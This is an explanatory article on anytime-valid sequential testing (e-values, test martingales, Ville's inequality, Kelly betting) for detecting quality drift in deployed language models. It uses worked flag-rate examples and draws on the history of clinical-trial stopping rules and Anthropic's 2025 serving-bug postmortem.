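# Monitoring deployed language models for drift with tests that stay valid under continuous checking

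## Why does repeated checking of a deployed model raise false alarms?

Drift monitoring means checking whether a deployed AI system's behavior has moved away from what its developers measured before release. For a language model, a trained classifier, a person, or a second language model usually scores each output that users receive, typically with a number between 0 and 1. The monitor receives these scores one at a time and should raise an alarm when the system becomes worse than before.

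Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, frames the problem this way and lists what can change such a stream. New groups of users arrive, and prompts can change even when the users don't. Someone updates the documents that a retrieval system adds to the prompt. Developers release a new model version, change the tools it can call, or revise its refusal policy, and some users try to make it misbehave. Faults in the software or hardware that serve the model can also make its text worse, even if the model itself hasn't changed. An alarm may lead to an audit, human review, a switch to a fallback system or the suspension of a feature, so a false alarm can waste effort or disrupt the service needlessly.

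### A fault that the evaluations missed

Anthropic had three overlapping serving failures in August and September 2025. According to its report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first began on August 5, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, the way requests are spread over machines, sent more requests to the wrong servers. At the peak two days later, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Two more bugs appeared in the last week of August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other, a compiler fault, could exclude the most probable next word from the model's choices.

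Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not pick up the degradation that users were describing. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid some of the damage, and privacy controls kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the link to that day's load-balancing change was not obvious at first. In its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic says detailed reports from the community helped it identify and isolate the bugs. One of the remedies it announced was running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

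Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second episode, in the spring of 2026, to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a caching bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) that capped the length of answers. None of these changed the model itself. The company writes that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Statistical tests are designed to make that distinction, and continuous evaluation means running such a test repeatedly.

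### One test, used once

Suppose a judge flags 2% of an assistant's outputs as faulty when the assistant is working normally and 5% after a regression (an unintended change for the worse). The team collects 1,000 outputs and counts the flags. If the assistant is working normally, there should be about 20, give or take four or five.

The null hypothesis is a precise statement of "nothing is wrong", here that the flag rate is 2%. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the team counts 30 flags. A healthy assistant produces 30 or more in about 2% of such batches, so the p-value is about 0.02. This is not the probability that the assistant is healthy. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) lists that reading among the common mistakes. The team chooses a significance level α in advance, usually 5%, and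 raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below it. An alarm from a healthy assistant is a false alarm, or type I error.

With 1,000 outputs and α at 5%, the rule raises an alarm at 29 or more flags. A healthy assistant reaches 29 in about 3.3% of batches. The regressed assistant, which averages 50, falls short of 29 in fewer than one batch in a thousand. The test is very good as a one-off check, and the argument that follows doesn't assume that it is weak.

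However, the guarantee depends on the analyst choosing a sample size n in advance, waiting until it is reached, and looking once. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) calls this ordinary procedure fixed-horizon testing. The probability that the p-value is at or below α is at most α for each n separately, but this bound does not cover searching through many values of n for one that gives a small p-value.

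### Fresh windows and growing samples

Suppose the team repeats the test every hour on a fresh window of 1,000 outputs. If each window has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the windows are independent, the chance that a healthy assistant triggers no alarm in n windows is 0.95^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 1 − 0.95^n, which reaches 64% after 20 hours and 95% after two and a half days. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the guide to a software library for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula to explain why it doesn't test each weekly batch of production data by itself.

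In the running example, the false alarm rate is slightly lower, at 3.3% per window, because flags come in whole numbers. This reduces the chance of at least one false alarm after 20 windows to 49% and delays the first one by a few hours on average.

Testing separate windows also fails to combine evidence from one window to the next. A smaller regression, from 2% to 2.5%, would push only about a quarter of the windows over the alarm threshold, however long it lasted. The natural remedy is to pool all the data since launch and retest the whole sample each time it grows. Successive tests then share most of their data, so false alarms build up more slowly than with separate windows. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classical calculation in 1969, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates the figures for two-sided tests at equally spaced looks. Those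 figures appear here beside the ones for separate windows.

| Number of tests, each at 5% | Chance of a false alarm, one growing sample | Chance of a false alarm, separate windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | almost 100% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% |

Pocock's figures assume normally distributed measurements with a known variance, but he reports broadly similar results for other kinds of data and other patterns of looking at the data. A simulation by Patra and Jha supports his figures. They simulated a study of two groups with 100 looks at the data, and 37.6% of the simulated studies ended in a false positive.

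### Why the growing sample always fails in the end

The 100% in the last row is less obvious for the growing sample than for the windows. More data ought to bring the observed flag rate closer to the true 2%, and it does. The test, however, measures the gap in units of its own standard error, and those units shrink as well. Write F for the number of flags among the first n outputs. The test statistic is

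Z = (F − 0.02n) / √(0.0196n),

where 0.0196 is 0.02 × 0.98, the variance of a single flag. At any one large n, a healthy assistant gives a Z that behaves like a draw from the standard normal distribution, and the two-sided 5% test rejects when Z lies beyond 1.96 in either direction. The law of the iterated logarithm describes the whole path of Z as n grows. With probability one, Z keeps returning to heights close to √(2 ln ln n), and that expression has no upper limit. Any fixed line, at 1.96 or anywhere else, lies below it eventually.

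A rougher argument explains the excursions by comparing Z after 1,000 outputs with Z after 100,000. Ninety-nine percent of the data behind the second value is new, and the correlation between the two values is only 0.1, so the second look is almost an independent test. The same is true of a third look after 10 million outputs. The arithmetic of separate windows applies to these widely spaced looks. Each hundredfold increase in the sample adds one new window, so an endless stream provides an unlimited number of them.

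How much this matters in practice depends on the threshold. The statistician I. J. Good, in a remark reprinted by Science 2.0, observed that the iterated logarithm grows "with fabulous slowness", and that one would have to sample for billions of years to be reasonably sure of a three-sigma result. √(2 ln ln n) passes 1.96 at around n = 900 but does not reach 3 until n is about 10^39. Good therefore considered the objection theoretical, which seems fair at three sigma if the worry is a near-certain false alarm. But for a team testing at 5%, the chance of a false alarm is already above one half at 1,000 looks. Johari and colleagues also found that the false alarm rate more than doubles by 10,000 samples, a modest number for an online service.

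A stopping time is a moment chosen by a rule that uses only the data seen so far. Any alarm a monitor raises comes at a stopping time, such as the first time the p-value is at or below α. For each fixed sample size n, the probability that p ≤ α under the null hypothesis is at most α. But if the monitor raises an alarm the first time p ≤ α, the false-alarm probability is the probability under the null that this ever happens, which is 1 for most ordinary tests. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, add that the problem may be hard to detect from the data afterwards. For example, 30 flags in 1,000 outputs are much weaker evidence if the team checked after every output and stopped at 1,000 because the p-value had dipped than if it had planned to stop there.

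Telling people not to check results early has never worked very well. Johari and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a commercial platform for comparing versions of a website, show a dashboard from a trial in which both versions were identical. A user watching it continuously would have seen the result cross the 95% line and declared a difference. Johari and colleagues still think the statistics should accommodate early checking, because people find it useful to detect a real effect sooner. The case is, if anything, stronger for a deployed model, because a faulty assistant keeps answering people while its operators wait for a preset sample size.

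### Planned looks and open-ended streams

Doctors faced this problem decades ago in clinical trials, which they want to stop early if one treatment is clearly better. Pocock and his collaborators surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had some form of interim analysis and most had no agreed rule for stopping. The standard remedy is a group-sequential design, which sets a stricter significance level for each interim analysis, or look, so that the overall false-alarm probability stays at 5%. Pocock's version uses the same level at every look: 2.9% for two looks, 1.6% for five, 1.1% for ten, and 0.75% for twenty. O'Brien and Fleming's version is very strict early on and close to 5% at the end. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, fixes in advance how much of the 5% the trial may use by each fraction of its planned size, so the number and timing of looks need not be set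 beforehand. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, date the acceptance of these methods by American and European drug regulators to 1998.

These methods all require a planned end. Pocock's levels depend on the number of looks, which the investigators must choose beforehand, and a spending curve is defined over fractions of a planned total. A trial has such a total because it enrolls a certain number of patients and closes. A deployed assistant runs until someone replaces it, perhaps in three weeks and perhaps in two years, and the number of outputs in that time depends on traffic. If the team plans for twenty looks and uses the whole 5% on them, it has nothing left for the twenty-first. It could start a new plan every month, but each plan has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, and over twelve months the chance of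 at least one rises to 46%. Planning for an enormous total keeps the guarantee, but the threshold is very strict in the early weeks if the 5% is allocated according to the fraction of the total reached.

The team could also spread the 5% budget over infinitely many windows, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on by halves, so that the sum never exceeds 5%. But by the twentieth window, the level has fallen to about 0.000005%, and an alarm requires 49 flags in 1,000 outputs. The regressed assistant averages 50, so the monitor would miss it in roughly four windows out of ten, and would miss it nearly always a few weeks later. Levels that shrink more slowly can delay this for a long time but can't prevent it. Levels that add up to 5% over an endless run of windows must tend to zero, so the monitor grows less sensitive the longer the assistant has run without regressing.

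The halving scheme also tests each window separately and ignores the data from earlier ones. Patra and Jha say that group-sequential designs are sound only while the checks follow the plan. For unplanned checks and monitoring with no set end, they suggest e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that stay valid at every stopping time. In their simulation, repeated p-values gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, and the e-process they tried gave them in 2.2%.

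## How can a test stay valid however often it is checked?

The theory of e-processes treats a statistical test as a series of bets. As Shafer (2025) explains in *What is Game-Theoretic Statistics?*, a statistician bets against a model's forecast, and the evidence against the model is the factor by which she multiplies her stake. In the running example, the forecast is that the judge will flag 2% of the assistant's outputs.

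### A bet on each output

Imagine a bookmaker who believes the assistant is healthy. Before each output, he sells tickets that cost 2 cents and pay a dollar if the judge flags the output. That price is fair if the flag rate is 2%. A gambler who suspects a regression starts with one dollar and spends about 3.1% of her current money on tickets each time. If the output is clean, she keeps 96.9% of her money. If the judge flags it, the tickets pay 50 times their price, and she ends up with 2.5 times what she had.

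She could stake more or less than 3.1%, which would change how fast the test reacts but not whether it is valid. Her particular stake makes the two factors equal to ratios of probabilities. A flag has probability 0.05 after a regression and 0.02 before it, so it multiplies her wealth by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. A clean output multiplies it by 0.95/0.98 = 0.969. After n outputs with F flags, her wealth is

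W = 2.5^F × 0.969^(n − F).

Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio: the probability of the whole record at a 5% flag rate, divided by its probability at 2%.

If the true flag rate is p, the expected factor for one output is 2.5p + 0.969(1 − p). At p = 0.02 this is 0.05 + 0.95, which is exactly 1. At lower rates the expected factor is below 1, so she loses on average. At 1%, for example, it is 0.985. The same bet therefore tests the wider null hypothesis that the flag rate is 2% or less. At 5% the expected factor is 1.046, so she gains on average.

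Here is an invented run in which the flags come quickly.

| Outputs so far | What has just happened | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 clean outputs | 0.73 |
| 11 | a flag | 1.83 |
| 31 | 20 clean outputs | 0.98 |
| 32 | a flag | 2.46 |
| 37 | 5 clean outputs | 2.11 |
| 39 | 2 flags in a row | 13.16 |
| 54 | 15 clean outputs | 8.25 |
| 55 | a flag | 20.63 |

About 29 clean outputs offset the wealth gained from one flag. If the team has set its alarm threshold at a wealth of 20, it raises the alarm at output 55.

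### E-values, test supermartingales and e-processes

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Each of the gambler's factors is an e-value, and so is her wealth after any fixed number of outputs. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis because it means she has made a lot of money in a game from which she should expect no profit if that hypothesis is true.

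A test supermartingale is a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow at any step under the null hypothesis. In symbols,

E[W_t | everything seen before output t] ≤ W_(t−1).

If the two sides are always equal, as they are here when the flag rate is exactly 2%, it is a test martingale. The condition allows the gambler to change her stake between outputs, provided the stake is predictable, meaning that she sets it using only past data, before the next output arrives.

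An e-process is a nonnegative process whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at every stopping time. Every test supermartingale is an e-process by Joseph Doob's optional stopping theorem, which says that nobody can make a fair game profitable on average by choosing when to leave. The theorem requires wealth to be nonnegative, because a gambler with unlimited credit could guarantee a profit by doubling her bet after each loss and leaving after her first win.

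Some e-processes are not test supermartingales. They matter most when the null hypothesis contains many probability distributions and no single bet works well against all of them. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a gambler who plays a separate game against each distribution, on the same data, and reports her lowest wealth across the games. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), however, uses the word e-process only for supermartingales.

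When the assistant is healthy, the gambler usually loses most of her money, even though her expected wealth is 1. If the assistant produces exactly 20 flags in its first 1,000 outputs, she is left with about five millionths of a dollar. The average stays at 1 only because a few lucky runs make her extremely rich. In a foreword for *ERCIM News*, Michael I. Jordan describes testing as distinguishing a losing series of bets that dwindles to zero from a winning one that grows exponentially.

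### Ville's inequality

By Ville's inequality, a test supermartingale has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α under the null hypothesis. For α = 5% the threshold is 20, so if the assistant is healthy, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying her starting wealth by 20, even if the team checks her wealth after every output forever.

The proof is short. Suppose the gambler quits the first time her wealth reaches 1/α, and otherwise plays until output N. Up to the moment she quits, every bet is fair or unfavorable, and afterwards her money doesn't change. Her expected wealth at output N is therefore at most 1. In the runs where she has quit, she holds at least 1/α, and in the others she holds at least zero. So

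1 ≥ E[wealth at output N] ≥ (1/α) × P(she has quit by output N),

and the probability that she has quit by output N is at most α. The last step is Markov's inequality, the general rule that a nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most 1 reaches 1/α with probability at most α. Since N can be as large as one likes and the bound doesn't depend on it, the probability that she ever quits is also at most α. For an e-process, the definition itself supplies the bound on expected wealth at the moment of quitting, and the rest of the proof is the same.

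The previous calculations with ordinary tests ended in a certain false alarm, so it is worth looking at how this alarm rule avoids one. Solving W ≥ 20 for the number of flags gives

F ≥ 3.16 + 0.0328n.

A healthy assistant averages 0.02n flags after n outputs, and the alarm line rises faster than that. The gap between them grows linearly with n, while random fluctuations in the number of flags grow only slightly faster than √n. At 1,000 outputs, the alarm requires 36 flags, about 3.6 standard deviations above the healthy average. At 10,000 outputs, it requires a count more than nine standard deviations above the average. A regressed assistant averages 0.05n flags, which rises faster than the alarm line, so its count is certain to cross the line eventually.

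With this protection, raising an alarm takes more evidence. The one-off test of 1,000 outputs needed only 29 flags. The 30 flags that gave it a p-value of 0.02 would leave the gambler with 7 cents, because a 3% flag rate fits the healthy 2% better than the 5% she is betting on.

The proof also discards some terms, so the true false-alarm probability is usually below α. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, keep those terms and obtain an exact equation. For a threshold b and any number of outputs N,

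1 = b × P(wealth reaches b by output N) + overshoot + expected losses + leftover wealth.

The overshoot is the average amount by which wealth exceeds b when it crosses, counted as zero in runs that don't cross. The expected losses come from unfavorable bets made before any crossing, and the leftover wealth is what remains in runs that haven't crossed by output N.

In the running example at a 2% flag rate, the bets are exactly fair and the leftover wealth shrinks to zero as N grows, so only the overshoot keeps the false alarm probability below 5%. Wealth always crosses 20 on a flag, which multiplies it by 2.5, so it lands between 20 and 50. The average over false alarms is about 27, which makes the chance of ever having one about 1/27, or 3.7%. De la Peña and colleagues use their equation to find lower thresholds that still keep this probability within α at every horizon. In this example,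 a threshold of about 15 would bring it to just under 5%.

### What the 5% covers

Statisticians call Ville's inequality time-uniform because one bound covers all times. The team's chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, whereas the hourly test ran a new 5% risk every hour. The team can check every second or once a month, or more often after a complaint, without changing that limit. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* applies the same reasoning to a deployed classifier, with the null hypothesis that its predicted probabilities are accurate. The chance of a false alarm at threshold c is then at most 1/c over the whole monitoring period, whenever and for whatever reason the monitoring stops.

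The 5% bound limits the chance that a healthy system ever raises an alarm. The chance that a given alarm is false also depends on how common regressions are. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 assistants, 10 of them regress, and all 10 trigger alarms. On average, up to about 50 of the 990 healthy assistants (5%) could also trigger alarms at some point. Five out of six alarms could then be false, even though every monitor meets its guarantee. If half of the assistants regressed and all of those triggered alarms, about one alarm in twenty could be false.

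The 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm is also calculated at launch, and the risk can be higher later if wealth has risen. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives a version of Ville's inequality that starts from a later moment. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that a test supermartingale ever reaches 1/α times its current value is at most α. If wealth has already risen to 5, it only has to quadruple to reach 20, so a healthy assistant may have up to a one in four chance of raising an alarm from there.

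The bound also requires every bet to be fair or unfavorable given what has already happened. This means the chance of a flag must stay at or below 2% after any history, including a recent burst of flags. The outputs can depend on each other as long as this condition holds, but a real stream may violate it.

### Why an average of 1 at each time is too weak

Computing an e-value at every look and raising an alarm when one reaches 20 is not enough to limit the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%. Markov's inequality guarantees that limit only for each look separately. Suppose each look produces an independent e-value that equals 20 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is exactly 1. The chance that at least one of the first 14 equals 20 is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%, and someone who keeps looking is certain to see one eventually.

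The sequence is not an e-process because someone who stops at the first draw worth 20 always ends up with 20, so the expected value at that stopping time is 20 instead of 1. The hourly test on fresh windows has essentially the same structure. A 5% test is equivalent to a one-dollar ticket that pays 20 dollars when the p-value is at or below 0.05 and the alarm is raised, and the team buys a new ticket every hour.

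The mistake is to leave out the money spent on losing tickets. A gambler who wins 20 dollars on her fourteenth one-dollar ticket has spent 14 dollars. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, requires anyone who makes several separate bets against the same forecaster to add up all the initial stakes and all the final capital before reporting a result. By that rule, her evidence is 20/14, or about 1.4. The gambler in the running example, by contrast, put in only one dollar and makes every later bet with what remains of it.

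The gambler could also divide her dollar among the tickets in advance. The halving scheme, which allowed 2.5% for the first window and 1.25% for the second, does this. She puts 50 cents on a ticket that pays 40 times its price if the first window gives a false alarm, and 25 cents on one that pays 80 times its price if the second does. Either ticket wins 20 dollars. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* proves that if the weights are fixed in advance and add up to 1, the running weighted sum of any sequence of e-values is an e-process, even when the e-values depend on each other. The sum can only increase, so it is generally not a test supermartingale, but its expected value never exceeds the original dollar.

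### Every valid monitor contains a bet

The halving scheme is a bet, though it was not designed as one. Every alarm rule whose lifetime false-alarm probability is at most α is also a bet. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* shows this using a process that is 0 until the rule raises an alarm and 1/α from then on. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that an alarm has occurred by any stopping time is at most α, so the expected value of the process at that time is at most 1. This makes it an e-process, and the original rule raises an alarm exactly when the process reaches 1/α.

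A less crude version shows the evidence building up. Suppose a rule has a false-alarm probability of exactly 5%, and a ticket pays 20 dollars if the rule ever raises an alarm. Before monitoring starts, the ticket's fair price under the null hypothesis is one dollar. The price then rises with each flag that makes an alarm more likely, falls during quiet periods, and reaches 20 dollars if the alarm is raised. Under the null hypothesis, the expected change in a fair price is always zero, so the price is a test martingale. Pocock's clinical-trial designs also contain such a martingale, though nobody needs to calculate it to use them.

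A method is admissible if no other valid method does at least as well in every case and better in some. Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen proved in 2020 that admissible anytime-valid methods must be built on nonnegative martingales. When the null hypothesis is a single distribution, any e-process can be replaced by a test martingale that is at least as large at every moment, so a monitor built on the martingale raises its alarm no later than one built on the e-process. When the null hypothesis contains many distributions, the best available e-processes are, under a mild technical condition, the lowest value across a family of such martingales.

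So a team that wants a lifetime bound on false alarms loses nothing by limiting its search to betting games. But the theorem doesn't show which game to play, since betting nothing also produces a test martingale, one that stays at 1 forever and never detects anything.

### From Ville to e-values

Jean Ville introduced test martingales in his 1939 doctoral thesis, where he called them martingales. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, he wanted to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's attempt to base probability on random sequences, and wasn't interested in statistical testing. Ville showed that any event with a small probability has a betting strategy that makes a gambler rich whenever it occurs. The 20-dollar ticket is based on this idea. He called his inequality the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning a casino's entire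 capital.

Abraham Wald arrived at the same process from statistics. His sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and stops when the ratio is large enough to reject the null hypothesis or small enough to accept it. Wald did not explicitly use martingales, as Wang and Ramdas (2024) point out in *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales*. His test can need far fewer observations than a fixed-size test. In an example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, the best fixed-size test needs 280 tosses to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with 5% error rates in both directions. A slightly conservative version of Wald's test needs about 140 on average, whichever coin it is.

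Wald's rule always ends in a decision, but there is no reason to stop monitoring an assistant because it seems healthy. Monitoring is closer to the work of Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling in the late 1960s. Their "power-one" tests can run forever if the null hypothesis is true and are certain to reject it eventually if the chosen alternative is true. Grunwald (2025), in lecture slides, says that e-values were implicit in Robbins's work and that little then happened until 2019. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* describes a more continuous history, including work by Vladimir Vovk and others in the 1990s, but also says that the subject grew quickly between 2018 and 2020, when several groups published closely related ideas under different names before settling on the term e-value. Glenn Shafer argued in a 2021 paper that scientists should report test results as bets, and the survey by Ramdas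 and colleagues brought the separate lines of work together.

### Changing the plan after seeing the data

Ville's inequality covers a test martingale and a probability distribution that are both specified in advance. The team may stop whenever it likes or carry on with the same plan, but the inequality alone doesn't cover a change to the later bets or to the data the team collects. Shafer therefore calls it careless to say, as he and others have, that the inequality lets an investigator look at the data and then decide how to continue. He also objects that "a theorem is never more than mathematics", and that some further principle has to connect it with evidence.

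Suppose the team sees wealth at 8.25 after 54 outputs and decides to use a stricter judge, or to examine only answers to coding questions. Shafer justifies such changes by a separate principle of testing by betting. If a gambler starts with one unit of capital and never risks more than that, then the more capital she ends with, the more her successive bets discredit the forecaster. She can make these changes without a complete plan, but she needs a new forecast, such as the healthy flag rate under the stricter judge, and she must bet against it with the 8.25 dollars she has.

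*Hypothesis testing with e-values* justifies much the same practice within standard probability theory. It proves that a team can switch from one e-process to another at a stopping time, multiplying the wealth accumulated so far by the new factors, and need not design the second e-process until then. The proof counts the team's personal judgment as part of the information available at that moment. Shafer finds this kind of extension awkward because the hypothesis under test would then seem to include probabilities for the team's own deliberations. The disagreement matters more for the foundations of statistics than for running a monitor, since both accounts allow the team to multiply the old wealth by the new factors. Both also require each new bet to be fair given everything the team already knows, so if a batch of bad coding answers prompted the change, the team can't bet on that batch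 again.

The two ways of reading the evidence differ after wealth has peaked. Suppose the team ignores the alarm at output 55 and the next 45 outputs are clean, so wealth falls from 20.63 to 5.1. The alarm was still valid at the 5% level, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest wealth ever reached, and the team may report 1/20.63, or 0.048, as a p-value. But Shafer insists that a gambler who keeps playing can claim only her final capital, here 5.1, and the running maximum of an e-process is not an e-process. If the team now switches to a new judge, its next bet starts from 5.1.

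## How is the test tuned, and how quickly does it find a change?

The gambler's stake affects how quickly the test finds a change, but not whether the test is valid. Her 3.1% stake is the best one if a regression raises the flag rate to exactly 5%, but we still have to define "best".

### Why the logarithm of wealth

Choosing bets to maximize the gambler's expected wealth when the assistant has regressed leads to ruin. At a 5% flag rate, every dollar she spends on tickets returns $2.50 on average, so she would maximize her expected wealth by spending everything on every output. After ten outputs she would have more than $9,500 on average, but she would lose everything at the first clean output, and the chance that the judge flags all ten is about one in 10 trillion. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it, because wealth that has reached zero can never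 recover.

Wealth is a product of factors, so its logarithm is a sum. If the logarithm of one factor averages g, then by the law of large numbers the logarithm of wealth after n outputs is close to gn when n is large. Maximizing g therefore maximizes the growth that the gambler will almost certainly see. John Kelly proposed this criterion in 1956, and Leo Breiman showed in 1961 that it also asymptotically minimizes the expected time to reach a high level of wealth.

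If the gambler stakes a fraction s of her money and the true flag rate is 5%, her log-growth per output is

g(s) = 0.05 ln(1 + 49s) + 0.95 ln(1 − s).

Expected log-growth g is largest, at 0.0163, when the stake is s = 1.5/49, or 3.1%, which makes her wealth a likelihood ratio. When both the healthy and the regressed distribution are known, no fair bet has a higher expected log-growth than the likelihood ratio. Betting too much reduces growth more than betting too little. Half the 3.1% stake gives a growth of 0.0133, and double gives 0.0093. At three times the stake, she loses money in the long run even though the regression is real.

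### From growth to detection time

The monitor raises an alarm when ln W reaches ln(1/α). If ln W grows by about g per output, this takes about

n ≈ ln(1/α) / g

outputs. For α = 5% that is 2.996/0.0163, or about 184. Wald's identity, which says that the expected sum at a stopping time is the average step times the expected number of steps, gives a more exact version: the overshoot must be added to ln(1/α). In the running example it adds about 20 outputs, so the average delay is roughly 204. These figures assume that the assistant is already faulty when the monitor starts with its one dollar.

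Reducing α from 5% to 0.1% makes false alarms fifty times less likely but raises the estimated detection time only from 184 outputs to 424, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of α.

No valid test that is certain to detect the regression eventually can need fewer than 184 outputs on average. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, such a test needs at least ln(1/α)/KL observations on average. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per output when the assistant is faulty, which is the same 0.0163. In the proof, each output supplies an average of 0.0163 units of information, and a test that always raises an alarm eventually on a faulty assistant, but does so at most 5% of the time on a healthy one, needs at least ln 20, or about 3 units.

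*Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) shows how to recover some of the 20 outputs lost to overshoot by adjusting the bets. Suppose wealth stands at 10. A flag would raise it to 25, but 20 is enough for an alarm. If the gambler gives up the surplus, she loses less after a clean output, because the factor rises from 0.969 to 0.980, and the bet is still fair. The adjusted test never raises its alarm later than the original.

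How does this compare with an ordinary test? By the usual normal approximation, a one-off test at the 5% level needs

n = [(1.645 √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 √(0.05 × 0.95)) / 0.03]² ≈ 190

outputs to detect the regression 80% of the time. (An exact calculation with whole flags gives a somewhat higher number.) The two methods look about equal, but 184 estimates an average delay and the actual delays vary widely. The gambler raises half of her alarms within about 145 outputs and 60% within 190, but needs about 300 to reach 80%. A team that can look only once, after 190 outputs, should use the ordinary test. The gambler's advantages are that some alarms come very early and that she eventually catches every regression of this size.

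The comparison also flatters her because she knew in advance that the new flag rate would be 5%.

### When the new flag rate is unknown

This is how her bet performs at other flag rates, at α = 5% and ignoring overshoot.

| True flag rate | Outputs needed, bet designed for 5% | Outputs needed, best bet for that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | wealth shrinks | 1,352 |
| 4% | 440 | 378 |
| 5% | 184 | 184 |
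| 10% | 47 | 36 |

Her wealth shrinks on average when the flag rate is below about 3.3%, so she will probably never notice a lasting rise from 2% to 3%. A regression larger than she expected is less of a problem because she still finds it quickly.

One remedy is to divide the starting dollar among several bets and add up their wealth, which keeps the guarantee. If the dollar is split equally between two bets, one designed for 3% and one for 5%, the total is always at least half of what the better bet would have made with the whole dollar. The split therefore lowers log-wealth by at most ln 2, which means detecting the 5% regression takes at most about 43 more outputs. With ten equal bets, the reduction is at most ln 10, or about 141 outputs.

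A mixture can also cover every possible stake. Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, which comes from investment theory, spreads the money over all fractions s between 0 and 1. Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, use a known bound for one version of it: after n outputs its log-wealth trails the best fixed stake, chosen with hindsight, by at most

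½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2,

whatever the data. This cost becomes negligible relative to n, so the mixture eventually grows at the same rate as the best stake. They prove that the expected detection time also approaches the ideal ln(1/α)/g as α tends to zero. At α = 5%, however, that limit is some way off. By this bound, the 5% regression could take about 410 outputs instead of 184, because not knowing the rate could cost more log-wealth (3.7) than the alarm itself requires (3.0).

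Part of this delay is unavoidable. Agrawal and colleagues show that when alternatives can lie arbitrarily close to the null hypothesis, no single test can achieve a delay proportional to 1/KL for all of them. Under mild conditions, the delay for most alternatives near the null must grow at least as fast as (1/KL) ln ln(1/KL). The extra factor, ln ln(1/KL), again comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. It grows very slowly, from 1.4 at the divergence in the running example to 2.6 at a divergence of one millionth.

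The other common approach is a predictable plug-in bet. Before each output, the gambler estimates the new flag rate from past outputs and bets as if the estimate were correct. This needs only one bet at a time and is usually easier to compute than a mixture, but the early bets rest on very little data. After ten clean outputs, the raw estimate is 0%, and a gambler who bet on it would lose everything at the first flag. Adding half a flag to the count and one to the number of outputs raises the estimate to 4.5%. To keep the test valid for the null hypothesis that the rate is 2% or less, she must also bet nothing whenever the estimate falls below 2%.

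### Betting on scores between 0 and 1

A judge may give each output a graded score instead of a flag, and its healthy distribution may be too complicated to write down as a likelihood. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, need only the healthy mean μ. For a score x between 0 and 1, they multiply wealth by

1 + λ(x − μ),

where λ is the bet. If the expected score is μ, the expected factor is 1. Wealth must not become negative at either extreme. A score of 0 gives the factor 1 − λμ, so λ can be at most 1/μ, and a score of 1 gives 1 + λ(1 − μ), so λ must be at least −1/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.02 the limits are −1.02 and 50. The gambler's original bet is the special case λ = 1.53, applied to scores of 0 and 1.

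A positive λ is a bet that the mean has risen, and it also gives a valid test of "the mean is μ or less". To detect changes in both directions, a team can split its dollar between a positive and a negative bet, which again lowers log wealth by at most ln 2 compared with putting the whole dollar on the better bet. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also suggest keeping λ within half or three quarters of its limits. With the cap at half, no single output can reduce the wealth by more than half.

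The test stays valid even if scores depend on one another or their distribution changes, provided that the expected score, given everything so far, stays at μ. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every test martingale for this null hypothesis has the form above. The bet can therefore detect only a change in the mean. If the judge's scores become more spread out around the same average, the game stays fair and wealth doesn't tend to grow. Detecting other kinds of change requires other bets, including ones learned from the text.

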